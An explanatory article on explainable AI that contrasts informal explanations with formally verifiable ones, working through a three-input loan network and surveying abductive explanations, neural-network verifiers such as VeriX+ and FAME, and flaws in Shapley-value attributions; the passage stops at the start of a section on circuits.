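# Verifiable and informal explanations of neural network decisions

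## What an explanation of a neural network decision claims, and how it can be checked

An explanation of a neural network's decision is an account of why the network gave a particular output for a particular input. Neural networks are the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence. An automatic procedure, rather than a programmer, sets a network's behavior by adjusting a large set of numbers until the outputs fit a body of examples. The network then computes each new answer by arithmetic on those numbers. No documentation says what the numbers mean, so nobody can look up the reason for a refused loan or a flagged X-ray. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the research field that tries to supply such reasons.

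Some explanations of neural network decisions are exact statements about the network, with steps anyone can follow to confirm them. Others are in ordinary words, like the reasons a loan officer gives a customer, and nobody has defined how those words relate to the network's arithmetic. A network with three inputs is enough to show the difference.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a bank scores loan applications on three facts, each coded 0 or 1: x1 for steady income, x2 for being an existing customer, and x3 for a recent default on a debt. The network computes

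h1 = ReLU(2x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x3 − x1), s = h1 − 2h2

and approves the loan if s ≥ 1. ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. The multipliers, such as the 2 in front of x1, are the network's weights. The two quantities h1 and h2 form an internal layer, and the values they take for a given applicant are its activations. The decision is the yes or no at the end.

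These weights are invented for illustration. A real network has many layers and up to billions of weights, which it learns from training data, or pairs of known inputs and outcomes. For a lender, the pairs would be past borrowers and whether they repaid. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes learning as finding weights for which the output approximates the outcome in those pairs and also predicts well for inputs with no known outcome.

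An applicant with steady income, an existing account and no recent default is represented by the input (1, 1, 0). Then h1 = ReLU(2 + 1) = 3, h2 = ReLU(0 − 1) = 0, and s = 3 − 0 = 3, so the network approves the loan. This record of the arithmetic on one input is called a trace. Most customers would prefer a sentence such as "approved because of steady income and no recent default."

Is the sentence true? With only eight possible applicants, the whole behaviour of the network fits in a table.

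| x1 (income) | x2 (customer) | x3 (default) | h1 | h2 | s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | approve |

Whether the sentence is true depends on what "because" means. If it means that the two facts together were enough for approval, the sentence is true, though the clean record is unnecessary, since the last four rows show that steady income is enough by itself. If it means that each fact was needed, the sentence is false on both counts. Without steady income the applicant still scores 1 and gets the loan, and with a default the score stays at 3. If it means that losing both facts together would have led to a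 rejection, the sentence is true, since (0, 1, 1) scores −1. If "because" introduces a list of what added to the score, the list is wrong. Income added 2 points, the existing account (which the sentence leaves out) added 1, and the clean record added nothing, because x1 cancels the effect of x3 on h2.

So this natural sentence has at least four readings, and its wording doesn't specify which one is meant. It is true on two of them and false on the other two. Each reading makes a definite claim about the network, which we can check against the table in seconds.

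### How exact the claim is, and how anyone checks it

A verifiable explanation is an exact claim about a model, together with steps that a third party can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, "Steady income guarantees approval" is a verifiable explanation when given with the last four rows of the table as its steps. Researchers would call it an abductive explanation, which is a smallest set of input features whose values guarantee the decision. An informal explanation, such as the customer's sentence, is an account of a decision in human concepts, with no fixed rule relating its words to the model's computation. For both kinds, the explainer that produces the explanation can be a person, a program or another model.

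How exact a claim is and how people check it are separate questions. People often prove exact claims and rely on a reader's judgment for loose ones, but there are many exceptions. The claim "Deleting the highlighted words lowers the model's confidence by 20 points on average" is exact, but researchers would normally check it by experiment on a sample of texts. A heat map that gives every pixel of a scan an importance score to three decimals also looks exact, yet the usual check is for a radiologist to see whether the bright patch is on the tumour. Researchers can also test a loose sentence by experiment if they draw a prediction from it. For example, if the clean record mattered, a default should hurt the applicant, but with a default, (1, 1, 1), the score is still 3. The weakness of this test is that a defender can always reply that the sentence meant something else.

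An experiment amounts to a proof only when there are few enough possible inputs to test them all. Running the network on all eight loan applications proves whatever the table shows. But 300 yes-or-no inputs have about 2 × 10^90 combinations, and an experimenter can try only a tiny fraction of them. A proof then has to cover whole sets of combinations at once.

Numbers alone don't make an explanation's claim exact. Haufe and colleagues complain that XAI researchers rarely state what a reader may conclude from a method's output, and under which assumptions. Their example is LIME, a popular method that scores input features by fitting a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. Its inventors never defined which features would be correct to highlight, so the only definition of the problem is the algorithm itself, and no result could show a score to be wrong.

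This seems to be normal in the field. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These percentages are rough, because the team compared only 25 of the model's answers with its own and found 88% agreement. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explainability tools. Among them, 44.1% reported difficulty knowing how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not evaluated whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. Yet about three quarters found the tools moderately or significantly helpful. People who dislike such tools may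 well have skipped the survey, but the combination is still odd and raises the question of what respondents found helpful.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. The customer's sentence about the loan is highly plausible because any lender would mention a default, and that familiarity would stop a reader from noticing that the clean record did not affect the decision.

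They argue from these definitions that a person cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because that would require knowing how the model reached its output, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. The reader's approval measures plausibility instead. By that standard, comparison with expert knowledge, the most common check in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues (44.1% of respondents), tests whether the model's supposed reasons resemble an expert's.

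Testing whether explanations help people do better at a task doesn't show whether the explanations describe the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their performance would improve, even though every highlight would be false as a statement about the model. In practice, they worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and believes the explanation describes what the model computed.

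Not everyone accepts that explanations should aim for faithfulness. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that people accept explanations from each other without any guarantee that they are correct. It proposes judging explanations by their coherence, which researchers can establish by studying the people who receive them. On this view, faithfulness helps but isn't necessary, and a listener who notices a contradiction can ask about it, since explaining is a conversation. This is probably right about what satisfies people, but it is less help to an applicant who wants to know whether a default would have changed the outcome. A coherent wrong answer would be worse for that applicant than no answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) takes nearly the opposite view. It says that plausibility is an incentive of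 the explainer and that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a perfectly faithful explanation. An explanation that condenses a process loses information, so it must differ from the process on some inputs, which makes it too easy to "refute" any method with a counterexample. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs. That seems right for summaries of a whole process. A narrow, exact claim, such as that steady income guarantees approval, avoids the problem because it covers very little of the process and is either true or false.

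Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes faithfulness as a validation problem that remains open. Researchers can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different things. Anyone with the weights can read every activation to full precision, but can't tell from the activations alone which description of them counts as the reasoning. Sun also treats utility as a separate property. An explanation has utility if it helps someone reach a concrete goal, such as a more accurate decision.

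### The model, the merits and the world

A faithful explanation of the loan decision would still leave two other questions unanswered. The first is whether approval was the right decision. Answering it requires a justification, which succeeds if its reasons support the decision, regardless of how the decision was made. A loan officer could defend the approval by citing the applicant's savings, which were not an input to the network. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* lists justification and persuasion as a purpose of explanation separate from, for example, finding out whether the explainer correctly understands how the decision was made.

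Someone else might want to know why people with steady incomes repay their loans. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that XAI methods by default explain the model, not why the predicted event occurs, and that presenting patterns inside a model as explanations of the world pushes the field towards pseudo-science. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) notes that lending is a tricky case, since writers often offer it as an example where explanations do concern the world. They can do so because the network causes the bank's refusal, which is itself an event in the world. An account of the network therefore explains the refusal, but not why borrowers repay.

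The difference between a claim about the model and a claim about the world matters once somebody acts on the explanation. Haufe and colleagues discuss a bank whose system advises a rejected applicant to increase their salary. Following the advice may well change the model's output, but users typically assume that it also lowers the chance of default, which the model does not establish. A model can even give weight to a feature that has no connection with the outcome. In one of their examples, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading. An explanation that cites age would be faithful to the model, but a doctor who concluded from it that age affects the disease would be wrong.

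*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar point about language models trained to predict human choices between risky options while writing out reasons. Even if those reasons are faithful to the model's own computation, they may not reflect what led people to choose as they did.

### A proof that explains almost nothing

If an explanation only has to make a claim about the model that anyone can check, every network already has one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that for a network f and an input x with f(x) = y, the trace of the network's computation is a formal proof that f(x) = y. (Mechanistic interpretability looks for causal accounts of a network's internal workings.) Each line of the trace follows from earlier lines by arithmetic, and anyone with the weights can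 redo the calculation. They call this the straightforward explanation. It is usually not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

The loan trace is short enough to read, but a language model performs billions of multiplications to produce a single word. A printout of them would be as rigorous as h1 = 3, h2 = 0, s = 3, but too long to follow. The loan trace also proves only that this applicant scores 3. The domain of that claim, the set of inputs over which it holds, is that one applicant. The trace doesn't show whether a default would have mattered, because that depends on another row of the table.

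An exact claim about input features can be just as uninformative. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) counts a set of features as a sufficient explanation if fixing them to their values guarantees the prediction, and notes that the entire input always meets this definition. "The network approved this applicant because of everything in the application" is true and easy to prove. A sufficient explanation is more informative when it leaves out more features. Tracing every possible input would at least cover the network's whole behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, link this trace to what other researchers call the brute-force proof, which gives a tight result but requires a very large amount of computation.

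The Court of Justice of the European Union has taken a similar view of traces. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), its press release on a February 2025 judgment, describes how a mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a contract after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the explanation must let the customer understand the decision and challenge it. According to CDBF, a banking-law centre in Geneva, a company cannot meet that duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every stage. The court asks for an account of which personal data the company used and how far different data would have led to a different result, which for the loan network means comparing rows.

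Whether a trace is a poor explanation also depends on who wants it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader starts with and what the reader wants to do with it. For example, an engineer looking for an arithmetic fault in a chip would want only the trace.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Most readers want an explanation shorter than the trace, which raises the question of what a shorter one must preserve. One short explanation of the loan network is that it computes t = 2x1 + x2 − x3 and approves the loan if t ≥ 1. This rule matches the network's decision for all eight applicants, and for (1, 1, 0) it also matches the network's score, 3. But under this rule a recent default lowers the score of a person with steady income by one point, whereas the network's score doesn't change. Someone who fitted the rule to the network's decisions would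 report, in good faith but wrongly, that the clean record counted in the applicant's favour.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of data, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the model's activations at that layer. The rival rule can be split into two internal parts, 2x1 + x2 and x3, to compare with h1 and h2. The first part matches h1 in all eight rows. The second matches h2 in six rows and fails in the two where an applicant has both a steady income and a recent default. The rule therefore reproduces every decision but misdescribes part of the mechanism. At a bank where nobody with a steady income had recently defaulted, both parts would match the activations perfectly, and no test on that bank's customers would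 reveal the error.

This definition conflicts with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in much of the earlier literature, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Researchers who rely on this assumption treat a method as unfaithful when it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. But the loan network and its rival make the same decisions through different reasoning, so a method that explained them identically would be wrong about at least one. The assumption is therefore unsuitable for judging explanations of a model's mechanism.

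A good explanation needs more than explanatory faithfulness, since the trace is perfectly faithful on its one input. The definition also sets no numerical threshold for "closely", and it requires that there be one correct internal account to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is, adapting a well-known argument for scientific realism. If an explanation successfully predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations have the effects it attributes to them, it would be something like a miracle for the explanation to be wrong. This is a reason for confidence but not a proof. Their companion paper opens with an awkward case in which two research teams studied the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model. Both explanations looked valid, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe them as mutually inconsistent.

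## Proving which input features were enough for a decision

Whether certain input values guarantee a decision has only one right answer, even if researchers disagree about the mechanism behind the decision. The loan network and its rival rule agree on all eight applicants, so "steady income is enough for approval" must be true of both or false of both. Logic-based explainability, also called formal XAI, tries to prove only claims of this kind.

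### Abductive and contrastive explanations

Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, sets out the usual definitions. Take a classifier κ, an input v with feature values v1, ..., vm, and the decision κ(v). A set X of features is sufficient for the decision if

for every possible input x: if xi = vi for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if it lost any feature. It answers the question "Why this decision?" A contrastive explanation answers "Why not another one?" A set Y of features can change the decision if

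for some possible input x: xi = vi for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

and Y is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside it can do the same. One example is enough to confirm that Y can change the decision, and anyone can run the network on that example. Security researchers would call it an adversarial example, an input altered so that the network changes its answer. Sufficiency is harder to confirm because it concerns every input that agrees with v on X.

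Three features have eight subsets. For the applicant (1, 1, 0), who has a steady income, an existing account and no recent default, the table of decisions shows the answers to both questions for each subset.

| Features in the set | Does fixing them guarantee approval? | Can changing only them bring a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| x1 | yes | no |
| x2 | no, because of (0, 1, 1) | no |
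| x3 | no, because of (0, 0, 0) | no |
| x1, x2 | yes | yes, with (0, 0, 0) |
| x1, x3 | yes | yes, with (0, 1, 1) |
| x2, x3 | yes | no |
| x1, x2, x3 | yes | yes |

The abductive explanations are {x1} and {x2, x3}. Both are "smallest" in that neither contains an unnecessary feature, although {x1} has fewer features. The contrastive explanations are {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

A hitting set of a family of sets contains at least one member of every set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set unhit. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa, so each family determines the other. Here the minimal hitting sets of {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} are {x1} and {x2, x3}. A set that hits both {x1} and {x2, x3} needs x1 and either x2 or x3, which gives back {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}.

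A set of features X is sufficient for a decision exactly when it is a hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each of them. If X shared no feature with some contrastive explanation, changing the features in that explanation could flip the decision while leaving X untouched, so X would not be sufficient. Conversely, if X is not sufficient, changing some features outside X flips the decision, and those features contain a contrastive explanation that X misses. It follows that the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The idea goes back to Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems, and programs that list every explanation of a decision now rely on it.

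In this literature, a feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one abductive explanation and necessary if it occurs in all of them. For this applicant, all three features are relevant and none is necessary.

### The deletion algorithm

With hundreds of features, there are too many sets to tabulate. The simplest alternative is the deletion algorithm, which starts with all features fixed and tries to release them one at a time. If the features still fixed guarantee the decision, the released feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again permanently. Two runs on the loan applicant give different results.

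| Order | Feature released | Still fixed | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | none | drop x1 |
| | x2 | x3 = 0 | (0, 0, 0) | keep x2 |
| | x3 | x2 = 1 | (0, 1, 1) | keep x3 |
| x3, x2, x1 | x3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | none | drop x3 |
| | x2 | x1 = 1 | none | drop x2 |
| | x1 | nothing | (0, 0, 0) | keep x1 |

The upper run returns {x2, x3} and the lower run returns {x1}, and both answers are correct. The algorithm returns {x2, x3} whenever it tries x1 first, and {x1} in the other four orders. A bank that ran it once could truthfully tell the applicant that an existing account and a clean record were enough, without mentioning that income alone was also enough.

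The informal sentence about income and default names the set {x1, x3}, which is a contrastive explanation but not an abductive one, because x3 is unnecessary given x1. The sentence is best defended as an answer to "What would have had to be different?", although most people would hear it as an answer to "What was enough?" Even for the first question it gives only half the answer, because losing both the income and the account would also have led to a refusal.

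### How a verifier answers a query

Each step of the deletion algorithm checks whether some input agrees with the fixed features but gets a different decision. A verifier can do this without trying the inputs one by one. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) describes a standard method, which encodes the network as linear constraints. If a is the number going into a ReLU, the encoding writes a = h − r, with h and r both at least zero, and adds a yes-or-no variable that forces one of them to be zero, so that h is the ReLU's output. The solver receives these constraints, the values of the fixed features and the condition that the decision is different. If it can prove that no solution exists, the fixed features are sufficient.

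With x1 = 1, for example, the loan network has h1 = 2 + x2, which is at least 2. The input to the other ReLU is x3 − 1, which is never positive, so h2 = 0 and the score is at least 2. No applicant with a steady income can therefore score below 1. This calculation replaces four rows of the table and would also cover every fractional value of x2 and x3 between 0 and 1.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) describes branch and bound, the usual procedure for larger networks. The verifier looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes a lower bound on the predicted class's lead over its rivals. A positive bound proves the claim. If the bound is not positive, a counterexample may exist, or the bound may just be too loose. (For example, if x is between 0 and 1, a method that treats the two terms in x − x as independent computes a range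 of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0.) The verifier then picks a ReLU and splits the problem into one case where its input is negative and one where it isn't. Each case is simpler, so the bounds get tighter. The procedure ends with a proof, a counterexample or, very often in practice, a timeout.

Splitting makes verification slow because n undecided ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states. A better method might avoid going through them all, but verification is NP-hard, so a verifier that answered every query in polynomial time would prove that P = NP. The proof converts logical formulas into ReLU networks. When a and b are 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b", and 1 − a computes "not a", so any logical formula can be turned into a ReLU network of similar size. A verifier that determines whether any input makes this network output 1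 also determines whether the formula can be true, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem. Because NP-hardness concerns the worst case, it doesn't establish whether the networks people train are among the hard cases. It also doesn't prove that the running time has to grow exponentially.

Finding an abductive explanation also takes many queries, about one per feature with the plain deletion algorithm. Other kinds of model are easier to explain. For decision trees, *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a method that finds an abductive explanation in polynomial time by checking whether any path to a different prediction is still consistent with the fixed features.

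### Restricting the claim to small changes

In the explanations described so far, the free features could take any value. Researchers first computed such unrestricted explanations for neural networks in 2019, and Marques-Silva sees "no observable improvements since then". He co-wrote the 2019 work, so he has little reason to understate later progress.

Some groups are still trying to compute these explanations faster. Queiroz and colleagues split the range of a feature in half, simplify the network separately for each half, and require the explanation to hold in both. This cut the time by about 40% for some deeper networks, but for smaller ones the extra bookkeeping often took more time than it saved. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) addresses the same kind of explanation, in which every free attribute can take any value in its interval. Savings of this size probably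 don't make much larger networks feasible, because one more undecided ReLU can double the number of cases.

Most recent work uses a weaker definition, in which a set of features is sufficient if the decision stays the same whenever each of the other features changes by at most a fixed radius ε. Existing verification tools could already check this, because it is the same question as whether a network resists small adversarial changes. The limit also helps with images, because if pixels outside the set could take any value, the proof would have to cover vast numbers of pictures that look like static, and the set might have to include most of the image.

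The choice of ε can change the explanation. Suppose the loan network accepts fractional inputs and each free feature can move by up to ε from (1, 1, 0). At ε = 0.5, the score cannot fall below 1.5, so approval is guaranteed with no features fixed and the explanation is the empty set. At ε = 0.6, the score can fall to 0.8, but fixing any single feature keeps it at 1.2 or more, so {x1}, {x2} and {x3} are all abductive explanations. At ε = 1, the explanations are again {x1} and {x2, x3}. Because the clean record is enough by itself at 0.6 but not at 1, an explanation must include its ε to be checkable.

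### VeriX+

VeriX, short for "verified explainability", applies the deletion algorithm with a radius ε to the pixels of an image. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriX+, a successor that tests the pixels in a better order and needs fewer verifier queries.

To choose the order, VeriX+ lets one pixel at a time vary within ε and computes a guaranteed lower bound on the score of the predicted class. A high bound suggests the pixel hardly matters, so VeriX+ tries to release the pixels with the highest bounds first. This tends to produce smaller explanations.

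To save queries, VeriX+ tries to release half of the pixels at once. One successful query then replaces hundreds, and after a failure VeriX+ splits the group and tries again. The result is the same as checking the pixels one by one in the same order. Within each query, VeriX+ checks the most likely rival class first, since a counterexample will probably turn up there. Users can also choose a variant based on an older algorithm, QuickXplain, which rearranges the order as it goes. This variant usually takes longer but gives slightly smaller explanations.

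The showcase example is a handwritten 2 from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel digit images. VeriX needed 187 pixels and 635 seconds to explain the network's answer, and VeriX+ needed 137 pixels and 51 seconds. If those 137 pixels stay the same, the other 647 can each get lighter or darker by up to 5% of the brightness range, the team's setting for MNIST, in any combination, and the network will still answer 2. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as one of the 647 turning from black to white.

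The average sizes that Wu and colleagues report are less striking than this example. For the image classifiers, the averages cover the first 100 test images, excluding those whose classification was safe with no features fixed. The VeriX+ columns use the version with binary search.

| Network | Size, VeriX | Size, VeriX+ | Seconds, VeriX | Seconds, VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, fully connected | 186.7 | 179.5 | 92.3 | 28.4 |
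| MNIST digits, convolutional | 105.7 | 100.8 | 439.2 | 42.0 |
| GTSRB traffic signs, convolutional | 569.0 | 355.8 | 1,897.6 | 251.0 |
| CIFAR10 objects, convolutional | 664.8 | 553.5 | 1,617.0 | 371.1 |
| TaxiNet aircraft steering, transformer | 150.2 | 91.2 | 749.2 | 377.5 |
| IMDB film reviews, transformer | 20.0 | 15.0 | 161.2 | 37.3 |

On MNIST, the gain is almost entirely in speed. The average CIFAR10 explanation still includes more than half of the image's 1,024 pixels, at an ε of only 1%.

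In one film review example, the explanation of the review's sentiment is the pair of words "intelligent" and "movies". This guarantees that small changes to the numbers representing the other words will not flip the verdict, but the guarantee does not extend to replacing those words with others. The team also left out reviews whose explanations ran to 50 or more tokens (words or pieces of words), so the average explanation length of 15 partly reflects that choice.

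Explanation size may help detect images unlike those a network was trained on. Wu and colleagues cropped traffic signs and CIFAR10 photographs to the size of the digit images, converted them to greyscale and fed them to the convolutional digit classifier. The explanations were noticeably larger than for real digits, and their size separated the foreign images from the digits better than the network's confidence did. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes also had smaller explanations, by about 28% for correctly classified digits.

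All of these networks are small. The fully connected digit classifier has 20 ReLUs and gets 93.76% of its test images right. Wu and colleagues say that their method does not yet scale to large language models.

### What happens when the verifier runs out of time

With larger networks, the verifier often cannot determine whether a feature can be left out of the explanation. Methods usually keep such features, which is safe because fixing an extra feature cannot break a guarantee. But the explanation then mixes features that matter with features the verifier could not rule out.

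De Palma and colleagues ran this standard approach on image classifiers with about 230,000 ReLUs, allowing 60 seconds per query. After several hours per image, the verifier had found no counterexamples. Every pixel in the explanations was included because a query had timed out, so the explanations were correct but showed very little about what the networks relied on. They report that exact results without superfluous features have been possible only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

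Their program, FaVeX, sorts the features into three groups: those it has proved safe to release, those for which it has a counterexample, and unknowns, for which it has neither. It also lets the unknown features vary during later queries, which gives the search for counterexamples more room. On a small tumour classifier with nine features, the standard method found one counterexample, for x6, and timed out on x7 and x9. The three-group approach got the same results up to x7, but then let x7 vary and found counterexamples for x8 and x9 as well. The standard method had released x8 as harmless, so the explanation grew from three features to four, but a reader can now see which of them are backed by a counterexample. The three-group approach also let FaVeX find counterexamples on the large image classifiers.

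### Approximations that err on the safe side

Another option is to verify a simplified version of the network. The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the error this could cause. If a set of features is sufficient for the merged network, it is provably sufficient for the original. If the set isn't sufficient for the merged network, the method restores some of the neurons and tries again. The explanation gets smaller as more neurons are restored.

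In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) keep the network but replace exact verification with fast bounds that run on graphics processors. They also want to release many pixels at once, without first choosing an order. This takes care because, in the loan network, releasing either x1 or x2 alone is safe, but releasing both allows (0, 0, 0), which the network refuses.

FAME gets around this by adding up the damage. For each rival class i, it computes an upper bound on how far that class could get ahead of the predicted class. The bound has a baseline b_i, which is negative when the predicted class starts with a secure lead, plus a worst-case contribution c_ij from each released pixel j. If

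b_i + Σ c_ij ≤ 0 for every rival class i, summing over the released pixels j,

then no combination of changes to those pixels can flip the decision. Finding the largest group that meets this condition is a knapsack problem, with one budget per rival class. FAME fills the knapsack greedily, and in single-round tests came within about nine features of the best solution on average while running roughly ten times faster. The bounds are loose when many pixels can vary at once, so FAME starts by allowing changes to only a few at a time, releases what it can, recomputes the bounds and repeats.

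On the convolutional traffic-sign network, this stage alone gave explanations averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, against 338 features in 185 seconds for VeriX+. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's explanations averaged 333 features even after a final run of VeriX+ to refine them, against 313 for VeriX+ alone. This is an exception to Boumazouza and colleagues' description of FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, though FAME was about six times faster there.

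The largest test used ResNet-2B, a compact CIFAR-10 classifier with two residual blocks, at an ε of 2/255. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME released only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels in a single round, but repeated refinement raised the average to 476, in about 32 minutes per image. The reported average for the full pipeline is lower, at 241 pixels. The two averages presumably cover different sets of images, since the pipeline's final step can only release more pixels. Even with 476 pixels released, the explanation still contains about 548, more than half the image, and nobody knows how many of those are unnecessary. FAME produced an explanation where exact methods could not, but I doubt a person could use it.

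Marques-Silva accepts that formal explanations can be too large for people to take in, and describes a way to make them smaller but less certain. A probabilistic explanation requires only that the decision hold with high probability when the features left out of the explanation vary at random. For example, if the other two facts about the loan applicant were decided by coin flips, the existing account alone would lead to approval 75% of the time. This claim is still exact, as long as the assumed probabilities are specified.

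### What LIME and SHAP estimate instead

Most people who use explanation tools get scores for individual features, not sufficient sets. LIME's scores are the coefficients of the simple model it fits, which is a linear one. SHAP, the most widely used tool of this kind, estimates Shapley values, which the game theorist L. S. Shapley proposed in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. For m features, the score of feature i is

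φ_i = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

summing over all sets S of the other features. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's average output over inputs that agree with the explained input on S. In other words, imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time in a random order. A feature's score is the average amount by which revealing it moves the expected output.

If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0 and all eight applicants are equally likely, the expected output rises from 5/8 when no features are known to 1 when all three are known. SHAP's formula divides this increase of 3/8 into 5/24 for steady income and 2/24 each for the account and the clean record. This seems a fair account of the decision, but the same formula gives badly wrong results for some models. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes one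 with two inputs.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1, and x1 = 1 guarantees that output whatever x2 is, so {x1} is the only abductive explanation and x2 is irrelevant. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 1.25 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are known. Revealing x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and revealing it second lowers it by 0.25, so x1 gets the mean of these changes, a score of 0. Revealing x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and revealing it second changes nothing, so x2 gets a score of 0.25 even though it is irrelevant.

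The problem comes from the rows where x1 = 0, which have no bearing on why (1, 1) got its output but still enter the averages. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes how to choose values in such regions to make the scores arbitrarily misleading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and ReLU networks can compute all such functions. In an example from *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value. Létoffé and colleagues extend the result to models whose output changes smoothly with the input. These proofs concern exact Shapley values, so approximating them more accurately would not help.

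How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. The score of 0.25 correctly describes averages, and "misleading" here means that the scores disagree with the logical definition of relevance. Someone who wants to know how a feature shifts the model's expected output might not mind. But a rejected applicant who sees a zero next to a feature will surely conclude that the feature made no difference. The proofs show that this conclusion can be wrong, but not how often. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) found failures in several datasets, though the scores were more trustworthy in one, parity5+5, because nearly all its features were relevant.

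Létoffé and colleagues propose a repair that keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient for the decision and to 0 if it isn't. Political scientists measure a voter's power in a similar way, by how often that voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. With this change, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the two-input example, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. For the loan applicant, steady income scores 2/3 and the other two features score 1/6 each, which gives the same ranking as before.

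The nuSHAP tool estimates the repaired scores. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1 and concentrates on the top five features. Mean agreement was 0.84 on the small iris dataset, between 0.3 and 0.4 on the adult dataset, and 0.00 for a neural network classifying MNIST digits. Their conclusion that there is essentially no correlation therefore overstates the disagreement. The rankings do differ severely on MNIST, but that alone doesn't show which is better.

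For a complex model such as that network, nuSHAP also gives up proving sufficiency. Checking every input would take too long, so it checks a sample, either from the training data or from the model's answers to chosen inputs. It counts a set of features as sufficient if no input in the sample contradicts it. Heuristic methods that look for sufficient sets, such as Anchors, also depend on sampling. When *Explaining, Fast and Slow* formally tested heuristic explanations, most were not sufficient.

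## Proving how the internal mechanism produces the output

Distinguishing the loan network from its rival rule requires a proof about the intermediate steps, h1 and h2. A proof that steady income guarantees approval is not enough. In mechanistic interpretability, claims about intermediate steps usually concern a circuit, which is a part of a network thought to produce a particular behaviour.

### Circuits and patching

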